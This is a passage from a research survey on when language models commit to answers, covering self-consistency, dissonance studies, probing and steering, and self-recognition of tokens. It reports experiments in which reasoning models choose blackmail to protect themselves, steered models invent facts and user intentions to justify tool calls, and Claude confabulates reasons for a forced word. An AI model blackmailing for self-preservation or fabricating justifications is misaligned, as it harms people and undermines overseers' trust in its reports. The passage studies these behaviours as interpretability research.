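How easily a model is persuaded also depends on the subject. Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, tested four models on 12 health claims and found large differences in how readily conflicting evidence persuaded them, but it hardly persuaded them at all when the claim was clearly false.

### Evidence, copying or favoring one's own choice

A model might stick with a visible answer because it treats the answer as evidence, much as a person might trust a result in their old notes. It might also just copy the answer, since text often repeats itself and networks learn to continue such patterns. Or it might favor the answer because the model itself chose it, which would come closest to the way an agent stands by a decision.

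These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Would a plainly wrong answer persist? | Would an equally reliable answer from another model persist? |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is evidence | no | yes |
| The model copies the answer | yes | yes |
| The model favors its own choice | possibly | no |

To test for copying, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task it could do perfectly. In one condition, they replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time but its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time. Blind copying would have preserved both equally often. The result doesn't rule out copying in the harder latitude task, where uncertainty about the answer could make the model more likely to keep what is already written.

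Another possibility was that models give more weight to text in the context than to knowledge stored in their weights. To test this, the researchers invented cities and put 400 city–latitude pairs in the prompt, so that both the answer and the relevant facts were in the context. Gemma still changed visible answers less often (17.2%) than hidden ones (33.2%).

In one control, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that a different language model had given the first answer. The bias toward the first answer disappeared, and the final answer differed from the first in 33.2% of cases when the first was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. They conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency and depends on the answer being the model's own.

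However, the new prompt also told Gemma that the other model's accuracy was "unknown". It therefore changed both who had given the answer and how much reason Gemma had to trust it. If Gemma treats its own answers as fairly reliable, it could give more weight to them than to a stranger's without favoring its own choices. A better test would attribute the answer to another model with the same accuracy as Gemma. (Whether models can recognize their own text without such labels is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

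The rise in confidence doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose Gemma gives option b a probability of 0.70 and the sampler draws "b". If Gemma later treats that letter as an independent report from a source that is right 75% of the time, its confidence becomes

$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.75}{0.70 \times 0.75 + 0.30 \times 0.25} = 0.875.$$

This increase of 0.175 is similar in size to the one Kumaran and colleagues measured. It would still be a mistake, because the letter came from the same network and the same question, so Gemma would be counting the same evidence twice. But that mistake wouldn't require any attachment to the answer.

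In a long chain of thought, by contrast, trusting earlier tokens often makes sense, because a written intermediate result can record work that the network couldn't repeat in a single step. People also save effort by treating some questions as settled. Kumaran and colleagues cite an experiment in which people first judged which way a field of dots was moving and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned toward their first judgment. In one model of this behavior, people stop keeping track of the alternatives once they have decided. Gemma's behavior resembles this, but an ordinary language model still has the question in its context and can reconsider the alternatives at any time.

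### Essays written under an apparent free choice

Psychologists have long studied whether people favor what they have chosen. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people who act against their own views feel discomfort and may reduce it by changing those views. The change should be larger if they feel they acted freely, because someone following an order can blame whoever gave it.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, adapted a classic experiment of this kind for GPT-4o. The model wrote a positive or negative essay about Vladimir Putin, or a control essay. The researchers then asked it to ignore the essay and give its true opinion of Putin by rating him on four questions. In the first study, with 150 essays, the ratings moved strongly in the direction of the essay. The second study, with 900 essays, also varied whether the prompt offered a choice.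 In the "no choice" conditions, the prompt demanded a particular essay. In the "choice" conditions, the researchers told GPT-4o that it could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them.

The table gives the size of the shift in ratings compared with a control essay, in standard deviations (Cohen's $d$).

| Essay | No choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.01 | 2.75 |
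| Negative | 1.37 | 1.83 |

GPT-4o's ratings therefore moved further after an apparently free choice. The direct difference between the choice and no-choice conditions was large for positive essays ($d = 0.98$) but small for negative ones ($d = 0.25$). Lehr and colleagues attribute part of this gap to a slight tendency for the choice wording to raise all ratings.

They considered a simpler explanation, that a positive essay in the context makes later text more positive. This could explain the shift seen without choice, but they argue that it doesn't predict a larger shift with choice. They also had Claude 3.5 rate 600 of the essays for quality and positivity, and differences in these ratings didn't explain the effect.

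Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that every effect of a conversation on a language model works through its context, so a "context effect" can't be a rival explanation. They see no evidence that the choice instruction differs from other small changes in wording, which can have large and unintuitive effects on models. They also repeated the first study three times, varying whether GPT-4o wrote the essay or the user supplied it, and the ratings shifted toward the essay in both cases.

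This is good evidence that GPT-4o didn't need to write the essay for its ratings to shift. But Cummins and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison between choice and no choice, so their experiment doesn't test the most surprising result. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues reject the charge of anthropomorphism, saying that they had described the behavior as mimicry and denied that it indicated sentience. They also present new data that they say invalidate the criticism.

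Even if the choice effect is real, it doesn't show that selecting tokens commits a model to a position. GPT-4o generated its essays one token at a time in both conditions, but the prompt described only one as a free choice. A model trained on human writing may have learned that people defend positions they chose more strongly than positions they were assigned. To separate the appearance of choice from the act of writing, researchers could give GPT-4o an essay it didn't write, in a conversation where it appears to have chosen to write it. If the ratings moved just as far, the appearance of choice would be enough to produce the effect.

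The human findings are also less secure than they once seemed. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that a test of the essay paradigm with nearly 4,900 participants in 39 laboratories indicated that the paradigm may have deficiencies. A commentary on the data, *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, finds that people who wrote against their own views changed their attitudes only if they reported a high degree of freedom.

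Language models don't always show such effects. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) tests simulated people, each controlled by a language model, in three classic dissonance experiments. In one, a person rates items, chooses between them, and rates them again. Simulated people built around psychological theories of attitude change reproduced the human patterns, but a minimal version without those theories didn't change its attitudes in any condition.

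### How far "irrevocable" holds

A written token stays in the context, except in some newer designs that can replace tokens, but the model can still reject it. Gemma rejected the wrong answer about even numbers in roughly three cases out of four. The task was trivial, so it's striking that the error remained in the other quarter, though the fictitious adviser had endorsed it in some of those cases.

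Models can also abandon correct steps. In a physics question that Bigelow and colleagues analyzed, GPT-3.5 wrote an equation that works out to 8.9 m/s², the correct option. But at the start of the stated result, "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" only 29%, and the model wrote 9.8, the familiar figure for gravity on Earth. The equation did not determine the result that the model wrote next, and that result was wrong.

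Removing a sentence may also fail to remove the idea behind it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four reasoning models in a scenario where a model can blackmail someone to protect itself. They deleted a sentence from the reasoning, resampled the rest, and counted how many times they had to do this before the idea stopped reappearing. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four deletions and had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove and had a larger effect. The surrounding text can apparently lead the model back to the same plan, so in such cases the commitment is not in any one sentence.

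Inserting a sentence often has little lasting effect either. When Macar and colleagues added handwritten sentences that discouraged blackmail, the model's plan shifted in the nearby text about 65% of the time, but the overall rate of blackmail barely changed. Replacement sentences that the model had generated at that point in the reasoning worked much better, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Sentences taken from the model's reasoning in other runs were about as ineffective as handwritten ones, so a sentence's fit with the context seems to matter more than whether the model wrote it.

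Models recover less easily from errors that fit the context. After GPT-3.5 named Mia Sara as the actress, it also falsely claimed that she had appeared in the film the question asked about. Macar and colleagues measured this kind of persistence in a reasoning model by adding a misleading hint to multiple-choice questions, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They selected 40 chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint, kept the reasoning up to each sentence in turn, and sampled 100 continuations from that point.

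The model gave the wrong answer more often when more of the biased reasoning was kept. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. The hint also made the model less likely to reconsider its reasoning, since the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often with the hint. Each biased step seems to have been plausible enough to serve as evidence for the next.

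An ordinary opening, without a planted bias, seems to restrict models much less. In *Fork-Think with Confidence*, Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026) had three reasoning models begin each answer with greedy decoding. They found the token where the model was least confident, kept the text before it and sampled 32 continuations from there. The accuracy of a majority vote among these continuations differed from that of a vote among 32 answers written from scratch by less than five percentage points in all nine comparisons.

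On one set of competition math problems, Qwen3-8B scored 50.0% when it followed its greedy path to the end, 81.8% when it branched off partway and 80.1% when it started over each time. The opening words stayed in the context of every branch, but they rarely seem to have kept the model from reaching the right answer. These averages don't show whether the openings contained few serious errors or the model recovered from its errors.

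## Detecting decisions in activations before they are written

Comparing runs of the "DONE" game, as Shkolnikov did, can't reveal a leaning that every run shares. If the network already favors Paris before it writes anything, the token "Paris" may only record a commitment already present in the hidden states. To test this, researchers measure activations, the vectors that the network's layers compute, and then try to change them.

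### How probing and steering work

To train a probe for the city example, a researcher would write many prompts that give the model different reasons to name Paris or Rome. The researcher would save the hidden state $h$ at the last token of each prompt and label it with the city the model went on to name. A logistic regression probe learns a list of weights $w$ that turns a hidden state into a probability:

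$$P(\text{Paris} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The test uses new prompts. A common score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random Paris case above a random Rome case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

A high probe score shows that the hidden state contains information that predicts the answer, but not that the network uses this information or that the information is a decision. If half of the prompts mention the Louvre, the probe may only be detecting that mention.

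Steering tests for causal force. The researcher averages the hidden states that preceded "Paris", subtracts the average of those that preceded "Rome", and adds a multiple of the difference $v$ while the model runs:

$$v = \mu_{\text{Paris}} - \mu_{\text{Rome}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v.$$

For example, if the averages are (2, 1) and (0, 1), then $v$ is (2, 0), and steering with $\alpha = 1$ moves a state of (0.2, 3) to (2.2, 3). If the model now names Paris instead of Rome, the direction affects the answer. A large enough change in any direction can disrupt a network, so a good experiment also tests an equally large change in an unrelated direction.

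All runs of a prompt start from the same state, so a probe applied before the first generated token can't separate runs that end in "Paris" from runs that end in "Rome". A high AUROC at that point means that differences between prompts largely determine the answers.

### Tool calls that a probe predicts before the reasoning

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how well a reasoning model's activations predict whether it will call an external tool, such as a weather service, or respond without one. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks, When2Call and a set built from BFCL. Just before the first reasoning token, the AUROC for this prediction was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark and above 0.90 in the fourth. It dipped early in the reasoning and returned to nearly 1 by the end.

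The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, either the reasoning changed the outcome or the early prediction was wrong. The BFCL set mixes requests that the available tools can handle with requests that they can't, so a probe could do well there just by detecting whether a suitable tool exists, which is information already in the prompt.

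For the steering test, Esakkiraja and colleagues computed $v$ from the states before the reasoning and applied it to 100 new examples in each direction. They report that this changed the model's action in 7 to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The table shows the percentages for the strongest steering, with reasoning turned on.

| Model and benchmark | Push away from a tool call | Push toward a tool call |
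|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 |

As a control, they used a direction of similar size from an unrelated true/false task, and it changed no actions at all.

When steering changed the action, the written reasoning often justified the new one. Asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen normally wrote that it couldn't. Under steering, it wrote that the tool only adjusted volume, then concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. Two judge models gave the same classification to 58 of the 62 cases in which steering made Qwen call a tool on When2Call. In 53 of them, Qwen made up facts, default values or user intentions to support the call.

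However, the researchers applied the push to the generated tokens as well as the prompt, so it kept acting while the model reasoned, and the experiment doesn't isolate the state before the reasoning. With reasoning turned off, the strongest push toward a tool call changed only 29% of Qwen's actions on When2Call, less than half the rate with reasoning on, so much of the effect may build up as the model writes.

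### Answers that come before the explanation

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for answers to yes/no questions in models' activations before the models wrote out their reasoning. They used five instruction-tuned models that hadn't had the extra training that produces reasoning models. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and a probe read the hidden state at the final colon.

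How well it worked depended on the task:

| Task | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 |
| Judging whether an action is socially acceptable | 0.993–0.998 |
| Judging whether a sports statement is plausible | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 |

Deduction was also the task where writing out the reasoning helped most, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. For many of these puzzles, its activations probably contained no answer before it wrote out the reasoning.

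One anachronism question describes a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. A model can recognize the problem at once, which seems closer to perceiving than to choosing. Cox and colleagues similarly argue that the directions their probes detect represent general concepts such as implausibility, rather than a statement like "my answer is A".

The early answers were also easy to overturn with misleading reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed the answer in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But replacing it with reasoning that contained a subtle mistake changed between 52% and 78% of the anachronism answers, although the probes had predicted those answers almost perfectly. An answer that a few misleading sentences can reverse is not yet a causal commitment, because a causal commitment has to exclude the alternatives.

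In the steering test, steering along the probe's direction changed more answers than steering along random perpendicular directions of the same length. Some of the resulting explanations contained false premises, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others had true premises and a conclusion that contradicted them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest." Cox and colleagues argue that in such cases steering changed the answer without going through the written reasoning.

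They acknowledge, though, that the steering also acted on the answer tokens and may have biased them directly. It may also have worked by damaging the model's reasoning. In a random sample of 200 steered explanations, the judge model labeled 108 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. On GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model they tried, steering had a negligible effect compared with random directions. They suggest that reasoning models depend more on the text they generate.

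Refusals show a similar early signal. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that a probe can barely predict whether a model will refuse a request for most of the prompt, but that its accuracy rises sharply near the end. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts.

Activations can show a leaning toward one answer just before the model writes the other. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. Driving is the right answer because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo then questioned an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 10 of 16 runs that ended in "walk" and for 5 of 6 that ended in "drive". On unrelated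 text, it answered "walk" only 17% of the time.

Six runs is a very small sample, and the oracle was sensitive to wording. When the recommendation itself was visible, the oracle got 2 of 16 right with one phrasing of the question and 11 with another. Still, where runs of the same prompt ended differently, the sampled tokens must have caused the difference.

### The commitment boundary

Instead of training a probe, researchers can make the model answer partway through its reasoning, as Bogdan and colleagues did. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut each chain of thought after every sentence, closed the reasoning and added a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is". They recorded the probability $p_i$ of the model's top answer after sentence $i$. The commitment boundary $i^*$ is the sentence with the largest rise in that probability:

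$$\Delta_i = p_i - p_{i-1}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_{1 \le i \le n} \Delta_i.$$

If the probability is 0.20 before the reasoning and 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.92 after the first four sentences, the boundary is the third sentence.

Every chain has a largest rise in confidence, even if confidence climbs almost evenly, so the definition alone can't show that models commit suddenly. Better evidence is that in GPT-OSS 20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues had already dropped chains where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and those where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. Confidence therefore had to rise substantially over each remaining chain, though not necessarily in one sentence.

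The boundary came after 13–23% of the reasoning tokens in Gemma 4 26B and after 43–68% in GPT-OSS 20B, depending on the dataset. Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after this point "epiphenomenal", meaning it has little or no effect on the answer, even when the model seems to be checking its work.

They tested this by changing numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to competition math problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the model kept its answer in 95% of runs. When they cut the chain at the boundary and altered 20% of the numbers before it, the model kept its answer in 61%. With half the numbers altered, these rates fell to 72% and 27%. The later text therefore matters less than the earlier text, but "epiphenomenal" is too strong, since altering half the later numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers. The model also had an advantage when only the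 later text was altered, because the chain still contained the intact derivation from before the boundary.

Models often went through confident interim answers before the boundary. Scalena and colleagues compared different chains that GPT-OSS 20B had sampled for the same math problem and found that their sets of interim answers had a median overlap of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random sampling therefore affected the path a chain took more than which interim answers appeared in it.

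Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, used a similar interruption method but took the last switch of the forced answer as the moment of decision. In Qwen3-4B, the answer switched in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last switch. The answer almost never switched when the task was to select a tool, which agrees with the early signals that Esakkiraja and colleagues found. Datta and colleagues didn't limit their analysis to questions that required reasoning, which probably helps explain why so many answers were stable from the start.

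### Measuring the preference between two answers

A model can favor one answer without being about to give it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measure this directly from the model's probabilities. At each position $t$, they compute the probability $P_t$ that the model would continue with a specified wording of each answer, such as "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". (If several wordings count as the same answer, they add the probabilities.) The score is

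$$\delta_t = \log P_t(\text{yes}) - \log P_t(\text{no}).$$

Suppose the model gives the "yes" wording a probability of 0.08 and the "no" wording 0.01. Then $\delta_t$ is $\log 8 \approx 2.08$, and "yes" has 89% of the two answers' combined probability. Other continuations, such as the next line of the calculation, have a total probability of 0.91.

Let $\tau_{\text{onset}}$ be the token at which a program can first read the answer from the text, $a_t$ the answer that the score favors at position $t$, and $a^\star$ the final answer. The commitment time is

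$$\tau_{\text{commit}} = \min\{t < \tau_{\text{onset}} : |\delta_t| \ge 2,\; a_s = a^\star \text{ for all } s \in [t, \tau_{\text{onset}})\}.$$

The model commits at the first token where it favors its eventual answer by a clear margin and after which it never favors the other answer. A margin of 2 corresponds to a share of about 88%. The lead is the number of tokens between the commitment and the readable answer.

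Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B fill in five-line templates, mostly to decide whether the sum of four numbers was even. The decision could be detected in the model's activations an average of 17 to 20 tokens before the verdict on the fifth line. But the fourth line already shows whether the sum is even or odd, so part of this lead may come from that line.

The result is more striking in their comparison task, where the model had to say whether one sum was larger than another. The lead averaged 31 tokens out of about 37, so the model's preference had usually settled within the first few tokens, before it had written out both sums. Only 84% of the answers were correct, but the score tracked the answer the model was going to give, including eight wrong answers that the model favored well in advance.

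Steering had little effect on the score. The strongest steering moved $\delta_t$ by an average of 0.115, while the typical distance from a tie was 2.58. It changed none of the generated answers.

### Decisions in a grid world

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the interruption method to actions. Their agent, built on GPT-OSS 20B, had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small map. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose left, right, up or down. They defined commitment as the earliest point after which the preferred direction no longer changes.

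Across 1,276 decisions, the median commitment came 49% of the way through. In the 753 decisions where the researchers could identify an explicit statement of the choice, the preference almost always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens. The preference changed direction six times on average before settling, and changes gradually became rarer. Scalena and colleagues describe a more abrupt process, but they looked for the largest single jump, while Okcu and colleagues looked for the last change.

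Okcu and colleagues then compared the influence of written text with that of activations. They gave the model the prompt from one decision and part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different action. The model assigned an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that matched the reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 to the one that matched the prompt.

They also inserted a sentence stating that the second-favorite action was correct. This changed the preferred action in every case where the model's probability for its eventual action was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where it was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence did so in 9.6%. So one sentence could change a preference that would otherwise have stayed stable.

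Edits to activations near the end of the available reasoning did far less. Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction, even though a probe at that location could predict quite well how settled the model's choice was. Replacing all the activations across a window of up to 12 tokens worked in 20.8% of cases at best.

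### Reading the next name instead of the decision

A model's reasoning often mentions options that it later rejects. Just before the model writes "Rome could also work", its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce "Rome". A probe on that state might identify Rome because the model is about to name it, whether or not Rome will be the answer.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) built a control for this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They used puzzles with several candidate answers and no surface feature that marked the right one. They trained the same kind of small probe twice on the same hidden states, once to identify the next candidate the model would write and once to identify its final answer. In the main analysis, the probes read the token just before the model first wrote a wrong candidate, when it hadn't yet written the right one.

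With Qwen3.5-4B, the probe identified the next name with .966 accuracy (chance was .234), but the final answer with only .221 accuracy (chance was .186). Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern (.867 and .240). The probe could identify the final answer mainly when the model was about to write it in its conclusion. Accuracy was .182 sixteen tokens before the answer, .393 four tokens before and .857 one token before.

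A probe might also fail because it's too weak. To check, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the correct answer to the hidden states. At a tenth of full strength, this signal raised the probe's accuracy from .221 to .317, so the probe could detect that kind of signal. The network could still represent its answer in a form that the probe misses.

An exploratory experiment suggests that naming a candidate is largely separate from deciding on it. Han and colleagues replaced the hidden state before one candidate's name with a hidden state from before another candidate's name. The model then named the other candidate in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% when they left the states unchanged.

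The pattern reversed when Han and colleagues had Qwen3-8B reason about multiple-choice questions. At points where the next option letter the model would mention differed from its final answer, they tested a probe that could draw on all the reasoning so far. At one layer, the probe beat the baseline by .628 for the final answer and by only .230 for the next letter, across 467 questions. The final answer was readable even before the model had mentioned any letter. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct letter 11.5%, so it wasn't just detecting the correct answer.

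The two settings differed in model, task, probe and positions, and Han and colleagues can't say which difference caused the reversal. Their attempt at a matched comparison failed because some probes didn't train properly. The final answer is also an easier target in one respect, since it stays the same throughout a chain while the next letter keeps changing.

This objection mainly concerns probes placed within the reasoning. It applies less to the probes that Esakkiraja and colleagues and Cox and colleagues placed before the reasoning, because the model usually isn't about to write its answer there. In the grid world, when Okcu and colleagues counted only the points before the first mention of an action as a choice, the probability of the eventual action rose in nearly the same way.

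### When a reading counts as a commitment

If a probe can predict what a model will write from a hidden state, that state carries information about the later text. To show that the information is a decision, researchers would also have to rule out that the probe detects a feature of the prompt or the next word. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because a different probe might find it.

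Steering can show that a direction affects the outcome, provided that equally large pushes in other directions don't have the same effect. It doesn't show that the network normally decides by moving in that direction, or when it decides. A more direct test would steer activations only at the last token of the prompt, not at the reasoning or answer tokens.

A stable answer preference comes closest to a causal commitment, because the model would have given the same answer at every later interruption. But researchers can identify this preference only after the chain is complete, and forcing a model to answer may make it choose when it otherwise would not have. A preference that is stable along one path can also be fragile, as the inserted sentences in the grid world showed.

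The timing of a probe's reading also matters. Halfway through a written chain, the hidden states reflect hundreds of earlier tokens, many of which the sampler may have drawn at random. If a model writes "the traveler loves art", a probe may then detect a preference for Paris long before the word "Paris" appears, but that preference could depend on the earlier draw. So the token that states an answer often seems to record a decision already made, which an earlier token may have helped determine. In a written chain, only a reading taken before the first generated token is free of this influence. Coconut's latent phase doesn't have this problem because it contains no sampled tokens.

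## Whether models treat sampled tokens as their own

If someone prefills a model's turn by typing "let's go with Paris" into it, that person made the choice, not the model. If models choose their tokens, we might expect them to distinguish the tokens they produced from tokens that someone else inserted.

An ordinary language model can do this only to a limited extent, because a typed "Paris" and a sampled "Paris" leave it in the same state. The most it can do is estimate how likely it would have been to write the word. Suppose someone prefills half of all replies, choosing word $w$ with probability $q(w)$, and the model would write it with probability $p(w)$. The probability that the model wrote it is then

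$$P(\text{own} \mid w) = \frac{p(w)}{p(w) + q(w)}.$$

If the stranger picks at random from 50 words, $q(w)$ is 0.02. When the model would write a word 30% of the time, the probability that the model wrote it is 0.94. For a word it would write once in ten thousand replies, that probability is 0.005. But the sampler occasionally draws such a word, and even an ideal detector would then wrongly attribute it to the stranger.

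### Lower entropy on a model's own text

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for signs that models recognize their own tokens by examining the models' next-token probabilities, without asking them about authorship. They measured the entropy $H$ of the next-token distribution in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Entropy is 0.69 nats when the probability is split evenly between two tokens and close to 0 when one token is nearly certain.

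Llama 3.1 70B, a chat model from Meta, read answers to the same 20 questions from itself and four other chat models. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers, and the gap was largest when the text was in the assistant's turn. When five models read one another's answers, each had its lowest entropy on its own, which suggests that Llama's result wasn't simply due to its answers being easy for any model to predict.

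The base version of Llama, which had only gone through pretraining, showed no such gap, but it was reading the chat model's answers, not its own. The gap was also essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters, and it reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. G. and Lindsey's summary figure, that entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own output, therefore doesn't fit the smallest models.

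OLMo-3 32B is useful here because its developers released versions from each stage of training. Each version read its own text and text from other models:

| Version | Entropy on own text, assistant's turn | Entropy on own text, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| After imitating example answers | lower | higher |
| After learning from preferred and rejected answers | lower | lower |
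| After reinforcement learning | lower, with a wider gap | lower, with a wider gap |

The gap appeared in stages that G. and Lindsey describe as training on text from other sources. These stages came before reinforcement learning, which trains the model on tokens that its own sampler drew and so might seem the natural way for it to learn which outputs are its own.

Part of the explanation is surprise. A token's surprise $S$ is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. If a model gives Paris 0.9 and Rome 0.1, its own draws have an average surprise of 0.33 nats. A writer with the opposite preference would cause the same model an average surprise of 2.08. G. and Lindsey appended different tokens to a fixed text and measured the entropy $H'$ of the prediction that followed. The results roughly fitted

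$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta.$$

Tokens that were more surprising than expected raised the entropy of the next prediction in both the base and chat models. Steering the hidden states toward high surprise also raised it, so the link is causal. A model could therefore have lower entropy on its own text just because that text contains fewer surprises.

In the chat format, however, $\beta$ was strongly negative, so entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. This suggests that the format itself has an effect. But all the chat measurements came from the start of a reply, where the first word may make the second unusually easy to predict.

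### Topics settled before the first token

G. and Lindsey also tested whether chat models settle on a topic before they start writing. Their eight open-ended prompts asked for a food, a sport, a chemical element, an art form, a technology, a historical figure, a philosopher or an invention. For each prompt, they sampled 50 completions at temperature 1 from a chat model and from a base model. In all eight categories, the chat model named fewer different topics than the base model and repeated its most common topic more often. They conclude that the chat model commits to a topic before its first token.

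Such a favorite is a leaning that every run shares, like GPT-OSS 120B's preference for "planet" in Hangman. The completions alone don't show that the network already represents the topic, because a prompt can determine an outcome before the network has worked it out, just as "17 × 23" determines the answer 391 before anyone multiplies.

A second experiment used prefills that departed from the likely topic. G. and Lindsey paired each open-ended prompt, such as "Think of a food", with one that named a topic, such as "Describe haggis". They took the opening of the model's own answer to the second prompt ("Haggis is"), placed it after each prompt, and sampled ten continuations in each condition. In all eight categories, the chat model's entropy was higher when the prefill followed the open-ended prompt. The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because the prefill narrowed down an open question.

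We'd expect this higher entropy if the prefill disrupted a plan, but an open-ended prompt may also leave more room for variation after the topic is fixed. A cleaner comparison would keep the prompt "Think of a food" and prefill either haggis or the model's favorite food.

### Swapping the stored question

Llama 3.1 70B can also report that someone prefilled its answer, at least when prompted to check. G. and Lindsey told the model there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its response. They asked it to answer the question, analyze its response and end with a verdict on whether the response had been prefilled.

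To find out what the verdict depended on, they edited the key-value cache, which stores results computed at earlier tokens for use at later ones. They replaced the entries for the user's question with entries from its partner question, but left the visible text unchanged.

- **Creating a false alarm:** The model freely chose a food and correctly reported no prefill. With the cache entries from "Describe haggis", it reported a prefill. This worked in all eight categories for at least one timing of the swap.
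- **Hiding a real prefill:** The researchers placed "Haggis is" after "Think of a food". They ran this test in the five categories where short prefills reliably triggered detection, and the probability of a "prefilled" verdict was 0.56 to 0.99. With the cache entries from "Describe haggis" and its equivalents, it fell to 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four.

The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer, so the comparison seems to happen when the model has to give a verdict. The part of the swap's effect that lay along the directions representing surprise and entropy did not change the verdict on its own, and the rest reproduced the full effect. The explicit verdict therefore seems to use a different mechanism from the one that links surprise to entropy.

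G. and Lindsey interpret this as a comparison between the answer and a stored intention. But the swap replaced everything stored about the question, not only a planned topic. After the false-alarm swap, the model was in effect processing an essay about pizza under a request to describe haggis, so its verdict could depend partly on whether the answer suits the question. The model must also have registered that haggis was an unlikely food for it to name, because it flagged haggis even as an answer to "Think of a food", which haggis suits.

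### Making a model accept a word it didn't choose

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to read a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and say which word came to mind. Lindsey forced the reply to be a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models typically called it an accident.

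Lindsey then repeated the conversation, but added a vector for the concept of bread to the model's activations while it read the sentence, before the forced word. The vector was the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread", minus the average for 100 other words. Claude Opus 4.1 now said it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason the word had come to mind.

To measure the effect, Lindsey used 50 random pairs of sentences and words and recorded the "apology rate", the share of replies in which the model disowned the word. Adding the matching concept reduced this rate significantly when Lindsey added it slightly past the middle of Opus 4.1's layers. Of the nine production models tested, Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest reductions, and many of the others showed smaller ones. There were three main controls:

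- Lindsey added the concept of an unrelated word, to check that the effect didn't come from disturbing the activations in general. The comparison between models counted only reductions beyond both this baseline and the one with nothing added.
- Adding the matching concept during the follow-up question, after the forced word, didn't produce a similar reduction.
- Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the added concept had overwritten the text.

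The timing control is the most informative because it shows that the model's answer depends on its activations from before the forced word, not just on whether the concept of bread is active at the time of the question.

Other claims about introspection in the same work are less well supported. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 directly whether it noticed an injected thought, it detected and named the concept in only about 20% of trials. *Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post that tests 14 open-weight models, argues that injection mostly weakens confident answers. Injection also made "yes" a more likely answer to questions such as "Is the Earth flat?", and the models were no better at confirming the injected concept than at confirming a different one. However, Macar, Yang and colleagues report moderate detection rates with no false positives in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*.

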